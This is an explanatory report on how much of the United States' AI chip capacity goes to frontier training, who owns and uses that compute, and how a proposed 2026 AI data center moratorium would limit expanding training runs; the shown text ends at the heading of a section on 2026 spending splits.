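# How Much US AI Compute Goes to Frontier Training, and How Much More Could Be Moved to It

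## What do "AI compute" and "construction freeze" mean here?

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centers. Each generation of leading models has generally needed more of this computing capacity, or compute, than the one before, and developers have added it mainly by filling new data centers with new chips. In 2026, members of both houses of Congress proposed halting data center construction in the United States. Under such a freeze, could AI labs still enlarge their training runs by taking chips from other uses?

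Even the largest training runs occupy a small part of the chips already in American data centers, so in principle a lab could use more of them for training. How many more in practice depends on what the other chips are used for now and who controls them.

### Chips, clusters and units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding the results. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

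A single accelerator cannot hold a leading model, let alone train one in a reasonable time. Operators therefore put several accelerators into a server, stack the servers in racks, and connect the racks with fast cables. The result is a cluster, a group of chips that can work together on one job. Training needs fast cables because the chips have to exchange results after every small step, and one slow chip or link can hold up all the others.

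A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that neural networks tolerate well. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little more than two H100e, and the older A100 as about a third of one. H100e measures only rated arithmetic speed, so two pools of chips with the same H100e count can have very different memory and network speeds, which can make one much more useful for training than the other.

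To get from chips to FLOP, take a cluster of 100,000 H100e that trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a real run reach only a fraction of their rated speed, partly because they wait for data and for each other, and partly because some of the work needs more precise numbers than the 8-bit format allows. Assume 30%. Then:

100,000 × (2 × 10^15 FLOP per second) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

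Doubling the number of chips doubles a training run's total compute, and so does doubling the number of days. A lab can therefore enlarge a run without buying anything if it is willing to wait longer or can move in chips from elsewhere.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and network included, so a cluster of 100,000 needs something like 140 megawatts of IT power. Outsiders often estimate the number of chips from power, because power lines and cooling equipment are visible and chip counts are usually secret. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so a megawatt supports more H100e with each generation.

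### Where a model uses compute

Work on a new model starts well before the run that produces it. Researchers train many smaller models to test data mixtures, designs and settings, and most of these are never released. They also run existing models to write, grade or filter training data.

Pretraining comes next. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data and learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). A common rule of thumb is that this takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, with 2 FLOP to make the prediction and 4 to work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 80 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 8 × 10^13, or 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about what the cluster above delivers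 in its 100 days.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt may be many thousands of tokens long, and generating those tokens often uses most of the compute in this stage.

Inference means producing tokens with a trained model. It takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token and becomes the model's main use of compute after release. The hypothetical model would use as many FLOP on inference as it did on pretraining after handling 240 trillion tokens for users, three times the number it trained on, and a popular model can handle more than that. Some inference chips generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, and others run models that the lab's own staff use to write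 code and run experiments. Moving all of a lab's inference chips to training would therefore stop some of its research as well as its service to customers.

The final training run is the run that produces a released model, not including the experiments done to prepare for it. R&D compute covers final training runs, experiments, data generation, and models that the lab never releases.

A final run's share of a country's chips also depends on the period measured, because runs end. A run that uses 10% of installed capacity for three months has a peak share of 10%, the fraction it uses while running. Its annual share, the fraction of the year's total chip-hours, is 2.5% if capacity stays constant. The peak share is the better guide to how much larger a run could get, because a lab planning a bigger run needs all its chips at the same time.

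### Owning chips and using them

The company that owns a chip often does not control what runs on it. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies own large numbers of accelerators and rent many of them out. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their capacity this way. Google uses its chips for its own lab, Google DeepMind, and for search and advertising, and also rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic. Meta uses many of its accelerators to rank posts and advertisements.

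Counting chips by owner therefore overstates how freely the cloud companies can reassign them and understates how much compute the labs can use. Installed capacity is also narrower than ownership because it excludes chips that a company has bought but not yet switched on.

A training run's headroom is the factor by which it could grow by taking over a given pool of chips. For example, if a run on 100,000 H100e could take over another 300,000 of similar quality for the same number of days, its headroom would be four. The main difficulty in estimating headroom is deciding which pools to count.

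### The moratorium bill

The most concrete proposal for a national freeze is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as H.R. 9442 on June 24 with nine cosponsors, and its operative sections match those of the Senate bill. The sponsors have a wider aim than most local fights over data centers, which mostly concern electricity bills, water and noise. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the measure as a pause in the development of AI itself.

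Section 3 begins with a definition. An "artificial intelligence data center" means all the buildings, equipment, structures and other stationary items, with server racks as the named example, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or operation. A site qualifies in either of two ways:

- It develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill leaves undefined.
- It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design or equipment allows either 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or liquid cooling of the hardware.

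Twenty megawatts can power and cool somewhat more than 10,000 H100s, which is a small site for a leading lab. AI sites can also meet the rack test easily. Two eight-chip H100 servers at full load draw slightly more than 20 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary web servers often draws less than 10. The definition would cover practically every large accelerator site in the country and would probably exclude most conventional data centers that do no AI work.

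From the day of enactment, the "construction or upgrading" of such sites, new or existing, "may not commence or proceed", which would stop half-finished projects as well as future ones. The moratorium has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, a share of the economic gains for workers, and conditions on later data centers, including the consent of affected communities and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The freeze could easily last for years under these terms.

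Section 4 would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

Neither section limits what owners do with chips that are already running. The bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the operative text does not cap training. The bill would let a lab take every chip it controls away from customers the day after enactment and use them all for one training run. The government might not find out. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each site, with powers of subpoena and inspection to verify them, but the required contents include energy use, water, noise and wages, not the number of chips or the split between training and inference.

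### Where the bill stands

The bill is not law and has made little progress in committee. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) showed no Senate action since the bill's referral to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee in March, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) showed no action on the House bill since its referral to Energy and Commerce and to Foreign Affairs in June.

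Political support for the moratorium grew faster than the bill advanced. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged passage of the moratorium outside the Capitol (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, had already endorsed a national moratorium in June (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) describes him as the committee's potential next chair. The current chairman, Republican Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed to a pause (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

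Support comes from both parties. Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium after the elections and pressed fellow Republicans to act before they lose their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the Trump administration has promoted data center construction, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Pending bills also lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a similar proposal is likely in the new Congress but its momentum is unclear. The present text therefore looks very unlikely to become law, and a successor could be worded differently.

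### Strict and buildings-only freezes

The word "upgrading" in the bill could change, and the bill does not define it. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing racks of H100s with racks of newer chips, in the same hall and on the same power supply, would seem to count as upgrading the data center. On this reading, the bill imposes a strict freeze, which bars new chips in existing data centers as well as new buildings. Replacing a broken H100 with another H100 looks more like repair than upgrading, but the text does not make this clear.

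The sponsors have described something narrower. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) summarised the ban as covering new data centers and the "expansion" of existing ones. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, 2026) also referred to "construction and expansion". The bill's long title and the heading of section 3 mention only the construction of new data centers. Swapping chips inside a building, within its existing power supply, is not expansion in the usual sense. On that reading, the bill is a buildings-only freeze, and owners may keep replacing old chips with new ones.

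The strict reading seems stronger for the current text. American courts generally consult headings and sponsors' statements only when the operative words are unclear, and "upgrading" is hard to read as meaning only "expansion". The buildings-only case still deserves equal attention, because a negotiated bill might well adopt the word the sponsors already use in public.

The two cases diverge more the longer a freeze lasts. Under a strict freeze, the national stock of chips can only shrink as old ones fail. A buildings-only freeze holds floor space and power supply roughly constant, but capacity keeps rising as owners install chips that do more operations per watt. Projects under way, converted buildings and sites abroad could also add capacity under some versions of a freeze, but the question here is about the chips already installed in the United States.

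## How much AI compute does the United States have, and who uses it?

At the end of 2025, AI chips equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s were running in the United States. A year later, the figure is probably between 20 and 35 million. Five frontier labs used about half of the 2025 capacity. The rest went to other cloud customers, ranking advertisements and posts, and work that outsiders can only guess at.

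All these numbers are estimates, because chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell and owners rarely disclose where they put them. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. One can estimate the US total by subtracting the chips that are not yet running from worldwide sales, then multiplying by the share located in the United States.

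### Chips sold

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia made more than 13 million of that.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch arrives at such totals. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch takes the revenue from AI chips, splits it among the chip models on sale, and divides each model's share by its average price. For example, it puts AMD's revenue from AI chips at about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2024. AMD's main model sold for $10,000 to $15,000, so AMD must have shipped something over 100,000 chips. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a finished product and orders the manufacturing. Epoch therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip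 from modeled production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin.

The estimate is weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon makes them mainly for its own data centers, so there is no outside revenue from which to work out how many exist, and the count rests on how many chips seem to fit in a few known sites. You et al. estimated that there were 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 2.5 million. Amazon then disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. The error of 1.1 million chips is only 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4% of the world total, because a Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's rated speed. The estimate of the total depends mostly on Nvidia, which has disclosed more about its sales than the others.

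Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it omits smaller designers and the chips that Meta designs for itself. It also still counts chips that their owners have retired. This hardly matters for now, because the world's stock tripled in 2025, leaving about two thirds of the capacity less than a year old at the end of that year.

### Chips running

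Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The servers still have to reach a data center, where technicians install and test them. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first revenue from new hardware. By late 2025 it had cut the delay to weeks.

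Epoch handles the delay by assuming that the chips running today are those sold up to one or two quarters ago. The choice between one quarter and two makes a large difference because sales are growing so fast. Buyers took about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the third-quarter entries in an Epoch AI table add up to about 3.9 million. Subtracting fourth-quarter sales from 20 million leaves roughly 16 million running at the end of the year. Subtracting third-quarter sales as well leaves roughly 12 million.

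The higher figure looks more likely. CoreWeave's record suggests that an experienced operator can install chips well within a quarter, though assembling the servers takes additional time. Long delays also tend not to last, because customers eventually stop buying chips they cannot plug in. Finally, when delays vary, applying the average delay to every chip understates how many are running. If some chips sit in storage for a year while others start running immediately, the quick ones come disproportionately from the latest and largest quarters of sales.

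Whole generations of hardware can run late. In early 2025, cloud companies received racks of Nvidia's GB200 but couldn't use many of them for months because they overheated. Epoch's later work allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

### Chips in the United States

The most commonly quoted estimate of the American share of AI compute comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of known AI clusters. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, and China had 15%. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and the known clusters may not be typical of the rest. If the United States has 75% of the world's running stock of 12 to 16 million H100e, it has 9 to 12 million.

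Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) has since estimated the shares from customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This estimate is better than the earlier one because customs records cover far more chips than a list of known clusters does. The two estimates of the American share are within three percentage points of each other, which is reassuring given how different the methods are. A 72% share means the United States had between 8.6 and 11.5 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

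Smuggling could distort trade records, since smuggled chips aren't where the paperwork puts them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs method had wrongly placed all of those chips in the United States, the corrected American share would be 69% at the median and 64% at the top of the range. The error is probably smaller, because many smuggled chips went through other countries.

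The 72% measures where AI compute is located, and a similar figure measures who owns it. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), called hyperscalers because of the size of their data center networks, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The two percentages are close only by coincidence. Hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a good part of their 71% is outside the United States. The United States also hosts chips that belong to SpaceX, CoreWeave and other owners outside the five. Location is the right measure here because a freeze on American construction would apply to a Microsoft site in Virginia but not to one in Europe.

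Users can also be in a different country from the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, much of which Chinese companies use through cloud services. Some of the 72% in the United States likewise serves customers in other countries.

### An estimate for late 2026

Nobody has published a count of the chips running in the United States today, but recent sales trends allow a rough projection. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 26% per quarter, so sales would rise from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026, a total of 33 million for the year. Adding the 20 million from earlier years gives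 a cumulative total of 53 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides a check on this projection. It reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. It also puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e. That is 22% of the 9.0 million projected for the quarter, the same share Google's chips had at the end of 2025. This match slightly overstates the projection's accuracy, because TPU shipments had just doubled in a single quarter, but it suggests the projection is at least not wildly off.

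Assuming the same installation delays and the same 72% share as before:

| Millions of H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide, cumulative | 20 | 53 |
| Running worldwide, one-quarter delay | 16 | 42 |
| Running worldwide, two-quarter delay | 12 | 33 |
| Running in the United States | 9–12 | 24–30 |

The middle of the last range is 27 million H100e. The uncertainty is wider than the table's range, because the estimates of sales, delays and the American share could all be wrong at once. If growth followed the older trend of 3.3-fold a year, which Epoch fitted to data up to late 2025, cumulative sales would reach 60 million. If growth were only twofold a year, they would reach 48 million. Growth shows some signs of slowing, but Epoch does not find them statistically significant and notes that buyers may have been between chip generations. Nvidia has only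 recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Given these uncertainties, 20 to 35 million H100e is a reasonable range.

Power is the main reason to suspect that the true figure is in the lower half of the range. Growing from 10 to 27 million H100e in one year means adding 17 million, and current Nvidia systems deliver about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The new chips would therefore need around 14 gigawatts, more than seven times the capacity of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. If builders and utilities could not supply that much in time, some of the chips are still in warehouses.

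### Ownership and the five labs

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 5 million H100e, more than any other company. Meta owned a bit over a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly another third. Epoch considers it unclear whether cloud rental, the hyperscalers' own AI labs, or products such as search and social media feeds use the most compute.

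Because chip ownership is a poor guide to chip use, Epoch AI built separate models of the five American labs with the most compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the derivations and most of the figures for 2024.

| Lab | End of 2024 (millions of H100e) | End of 2025 (millions of H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
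|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet times a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet times a largely guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Analysis of its data centers |

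The median estimates for the five labs in 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, between 38% and 51% of the operational chips worldwide. The total a year earlier was about 1.5 million, so the labs quadrupled their compute while the world's stock tripled. "Use" here means access to operational chips for research, training or serving users. Some of these chips may sit idle at times, and Epoch does not try to measure how often.

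Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, allowing for the installation delay. Epoch counts about 1,450 watts of IT power for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200, which is worth 2.5 H100e. OpenAI's mix of older and newer chips averages around 900 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.74 million H100e.

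The biggest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts refers to IT power alone or to whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch gives a 10% chance that it refers to whole facilities, in which case the fleet would be just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's spending supports the higher estimate, which assumes IT power alone. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, enough at the going rental prices to have about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

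The best available figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which wrote in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its own lead look large, so if the figure is biased, it is likely too low. Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, so a gigawatt provides somewhat fewer H100e for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

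Other evidence on Anthropic's compute is mixed. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. Anthropic rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs as well, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible. But it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo implies that it had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its chips too late in the year to affect the annual bill much, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Still, the gap is a reason to take the lower half of Anthropic's interval seriously.

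SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because most of its chips are in the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, which together equal about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or another 278,000 H100e. Rented chips and smaller sites probably added about 60,000 more, for a total of about 614,000. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

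### How Google and Meta divide their chips

The estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have much wider intervals than the one for SpaceXAI because both labs share chips with the rest of their companies. The estimate for Google starts from its chief financial officer's statement that around half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and "just over half" in 2026. Google did not specify whether this meant a share of power, money or operations.

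The cloud half is not all for outsiders, though. It includes the chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, but also search, advertising, maps, translation and other products. Epoch therefore needs two more shares, and has to guess both. It assumes that DeepMind and its models take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

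0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e running out of the 5 million that it owned, and 46% of this is about 1.6 million.

To support its cloud share, Epoch argues that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic's chips for serving users totaled less than 1 million H100e. Business use of Gemini should therefore have taken well under 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in Google's cloud half.

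The internal share is harder to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for an expense line that consists mainly of shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so DeepMind's research may well have been on a similar scale. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all of Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the 50–50 split between cloud and internal use. Training counts as internal use, so only 10% of capacity would have been left for all the consumer products, search ranking and advertising. That seems too little, because Google's advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's, which needs a great many chips. Epoch estimates DeepMind's overall share at 32 to 67%.

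Meta has made no comparable disclosure. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 1.7 million of those were running. Meta's recommender systems, which rank posts and advertisements, now use transformers, the same architecture as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. It credits these systems with much of the recent growth in its advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year.

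In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its "core business", not to generative AI. But capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI, so generative AI could have received less than half of the spending and still more than half of the AI chips. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the year's new compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the second half of 2025, Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI, hiring heavily and promising the lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

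Epoch uses a median of about 50% for the lab's share, with a range of 33 to 80%, and admits this is "vibe-sy". It adds roughly 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta rented. Meta had signed large contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and the AI cloud company Nebius, but most of that capacity was probably not running by the end of the year.

The uncertainty about these two labs partly cancels out for a construction freeze. If DeepMind had only 1 million H100e rather than 1.6 million, Google had 600,000 more in other uses. That would change how much compute DeepMind would have to take from other parts of the company or from customers, but not the total that Google controls.

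### Models that cloud companies serve

Some of the chips that run a lab's models are ones that the lab doesn't control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's.

Epoch's totals treat the two labs differently here because the labs account for the cloud companies' services differently. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and books all the revenue, so its 1.19 million H100e probably include the chips that run them. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of the income. If this was 20 to 40% of sales through these services, those sales were roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in total revenue, or 20 to 25% of its income from running models. But most of its compute spending went to research and training, so the services used only about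 10% of its chips.

OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch estimates that these chips would add as much as 25% to that figure, or a little over 400,000 H100e. OpenAI did not pay for the chips, and before 2026 it booked only a 20% share of the revenue from serving the models. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of this revenue, which makes it even harder to count the chips as OpenAI's.

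### The remaining chips

Worldwide, between 6 and 10 million of the H100e running at the end of 2025 were outside the five labs. Epoch has not attempted a full breakdown, but the estimates above account for much of this compute. Google had about 1.8 million H100e that DeepMind did not use, although Anthropic and other labs rented some of them. Meta used about 0.8 million for its recommenders and other core products. China, with a tenth of the world's compute, had between 1.2 and 1.6 million. Microsoft used up to 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models.

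That leaves roughly 2 to 5 million H100e with no identified use, depending on how many chips were running. The range is wide mainly because of the installation delay, so some of these chips may not have been installed yet.

The likely users include smaller developers that train and serve their own language models, and cloud companies that run open-weight models (models anyone can download and use) for paying customers. Microsoft and Amazon also have internal labs of unknown size, which Epoch thinks could have a lot of compute because their parent companies are so large. Other companies use accelerators to generate images, video and speech, to design drugs or to control robots. Governments and universities have some accelerators too, but the public sector's share of the clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fell from about 60% in 2019 to below 20% by 2025.

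All of this capacity is already in use. Epoch reports that GPU rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, and it attributes the tight supply to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. A frontier lab that wanted more of these chips would have to outbid another customer or wait for a contract to end.

### The labs' share of American capacity

The five labs' total of 6.1 million H100e is worldwide, but the relevant stock for an American freeze is the 8.6 to 11.5 million H100e in the United States. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 53 to 71%, which is an upper limit on the labs' share of US compute because it assumes they have no chips abroad.

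A better guess assumes that American labs have very little compute in China. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, so 80% of the compute outside China is in the United States. If the labs' compute is spread in the same way, 4.9 million of their 6.1 million H100e were in the United States, or between 43 and 57% of the national stock. Half is a reasonable working figure. Some of the biggest sites are certainly in the United States, and Colossus, Project Rainier and the Mississippi campus alone held about 1.2 million H100e.

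The labs' share has probably risen in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With the more efficient chips now on sale, that would be 10 to 12 million H100e combined, or between a quarter and two fifths of all AI compute running worldwide, up from about a fifth at the end of 2025.

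With growth on this scale, a later freeze would leave a smaller share of the world's compute outside the leading labs for them to absorb. Epoch illustrates this with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their fleets every year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

Labs also rent chips to one another, which changes who uses them faster than annual totals can show. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in the two data centers by mid-2026, and SpaceXAI kept perhaps 1.1 million of them. Google then arranged to rent another 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October, while it was renting out its own TPUs to Anthropic. Adding up the fleets of SpaceX, Google and Anthropic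 for late 2026 without subtracting these deals will count several hundred thousand H100e twice.

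## How do AI labs divide their compute between research, training and serving users?

OpenAI and Anthropic have put between half and three quarters of their compute spending into developing models, and most of the rest into running them for users. Final training runs are a small part of the development spending. At OpenAI in 2024, they took about a tenth of it, or 7% of the company's total compute spending. The chips a lab's own researchers use may therefore be the largest pool it could move to a final run.

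Labs rarely publish how they allocate their chips, so most of the evidence is about spending and comes from leaked investor documents, press reports and, since January 2026, the filings of labs that sell shares to the public. Cloud companies charge for each chip by the hour, so the way a lab divides its spending roughly matches the way it divides its chip time, if it pays similar prices for research and for serving users.

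### OpenAI and Anthropic up to 2025

The Information and The New York Times reported on financial documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year, plus $1 billion on research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what OpenAI was paying for research compute. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which implies $2 billion of actual spending. It added this to the training figure, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, and got $5 billion for R&D compute out of a total of nearly $7 billion. A three-year schedule would raise R&D to $6 billion, but would increase its share of the total only from 74% to 77%.

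These figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024, and companies have reasons to show investors flattering numbers. But the figures fit the other evidence. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and lost a lot of money, so its costs must have been well above $4 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would also leave it about half its revenue, which is plausible for a software company with unusually high running costs.

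OpenAI's compute bill rose to about $16 billion in 2025. Its audited accounts for the year, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, roughly support that figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts the total costs in those accounts at $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The comparison is inexact because some of that money may have been for things other than renting chips, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies.

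Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference, at about $8 billion each. On that estimate, R&D spending grew by 60% in a year while inference spending more than quadrupled. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models on its own chips. If those chips add 25% to OpenAI's total, R&D takes only 40% of the combined compute. But OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips to training, so the even split better reflects OpenAI's own choices.

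The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from projections that The Information reported in December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. Its inference spending is estimated from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which was reportedly 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin puts the direct costs at $2.7 billion. Some of this probably paid for customer support and other things besides chips, so R&D's share of compute may have been slightly more than the 60% implied by $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference.

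Two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table compares them with the American labs and includes the 2026 figures for Anthropic discussed below.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
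| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 50%, perhaps over 67% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A lab with few customers has little inference to pay for, which explains Z.ai's 95%. The shift at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 suggests that R&D's share falls as a lab's products become popular, though Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that it doesn't have to.

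### The split in 2026

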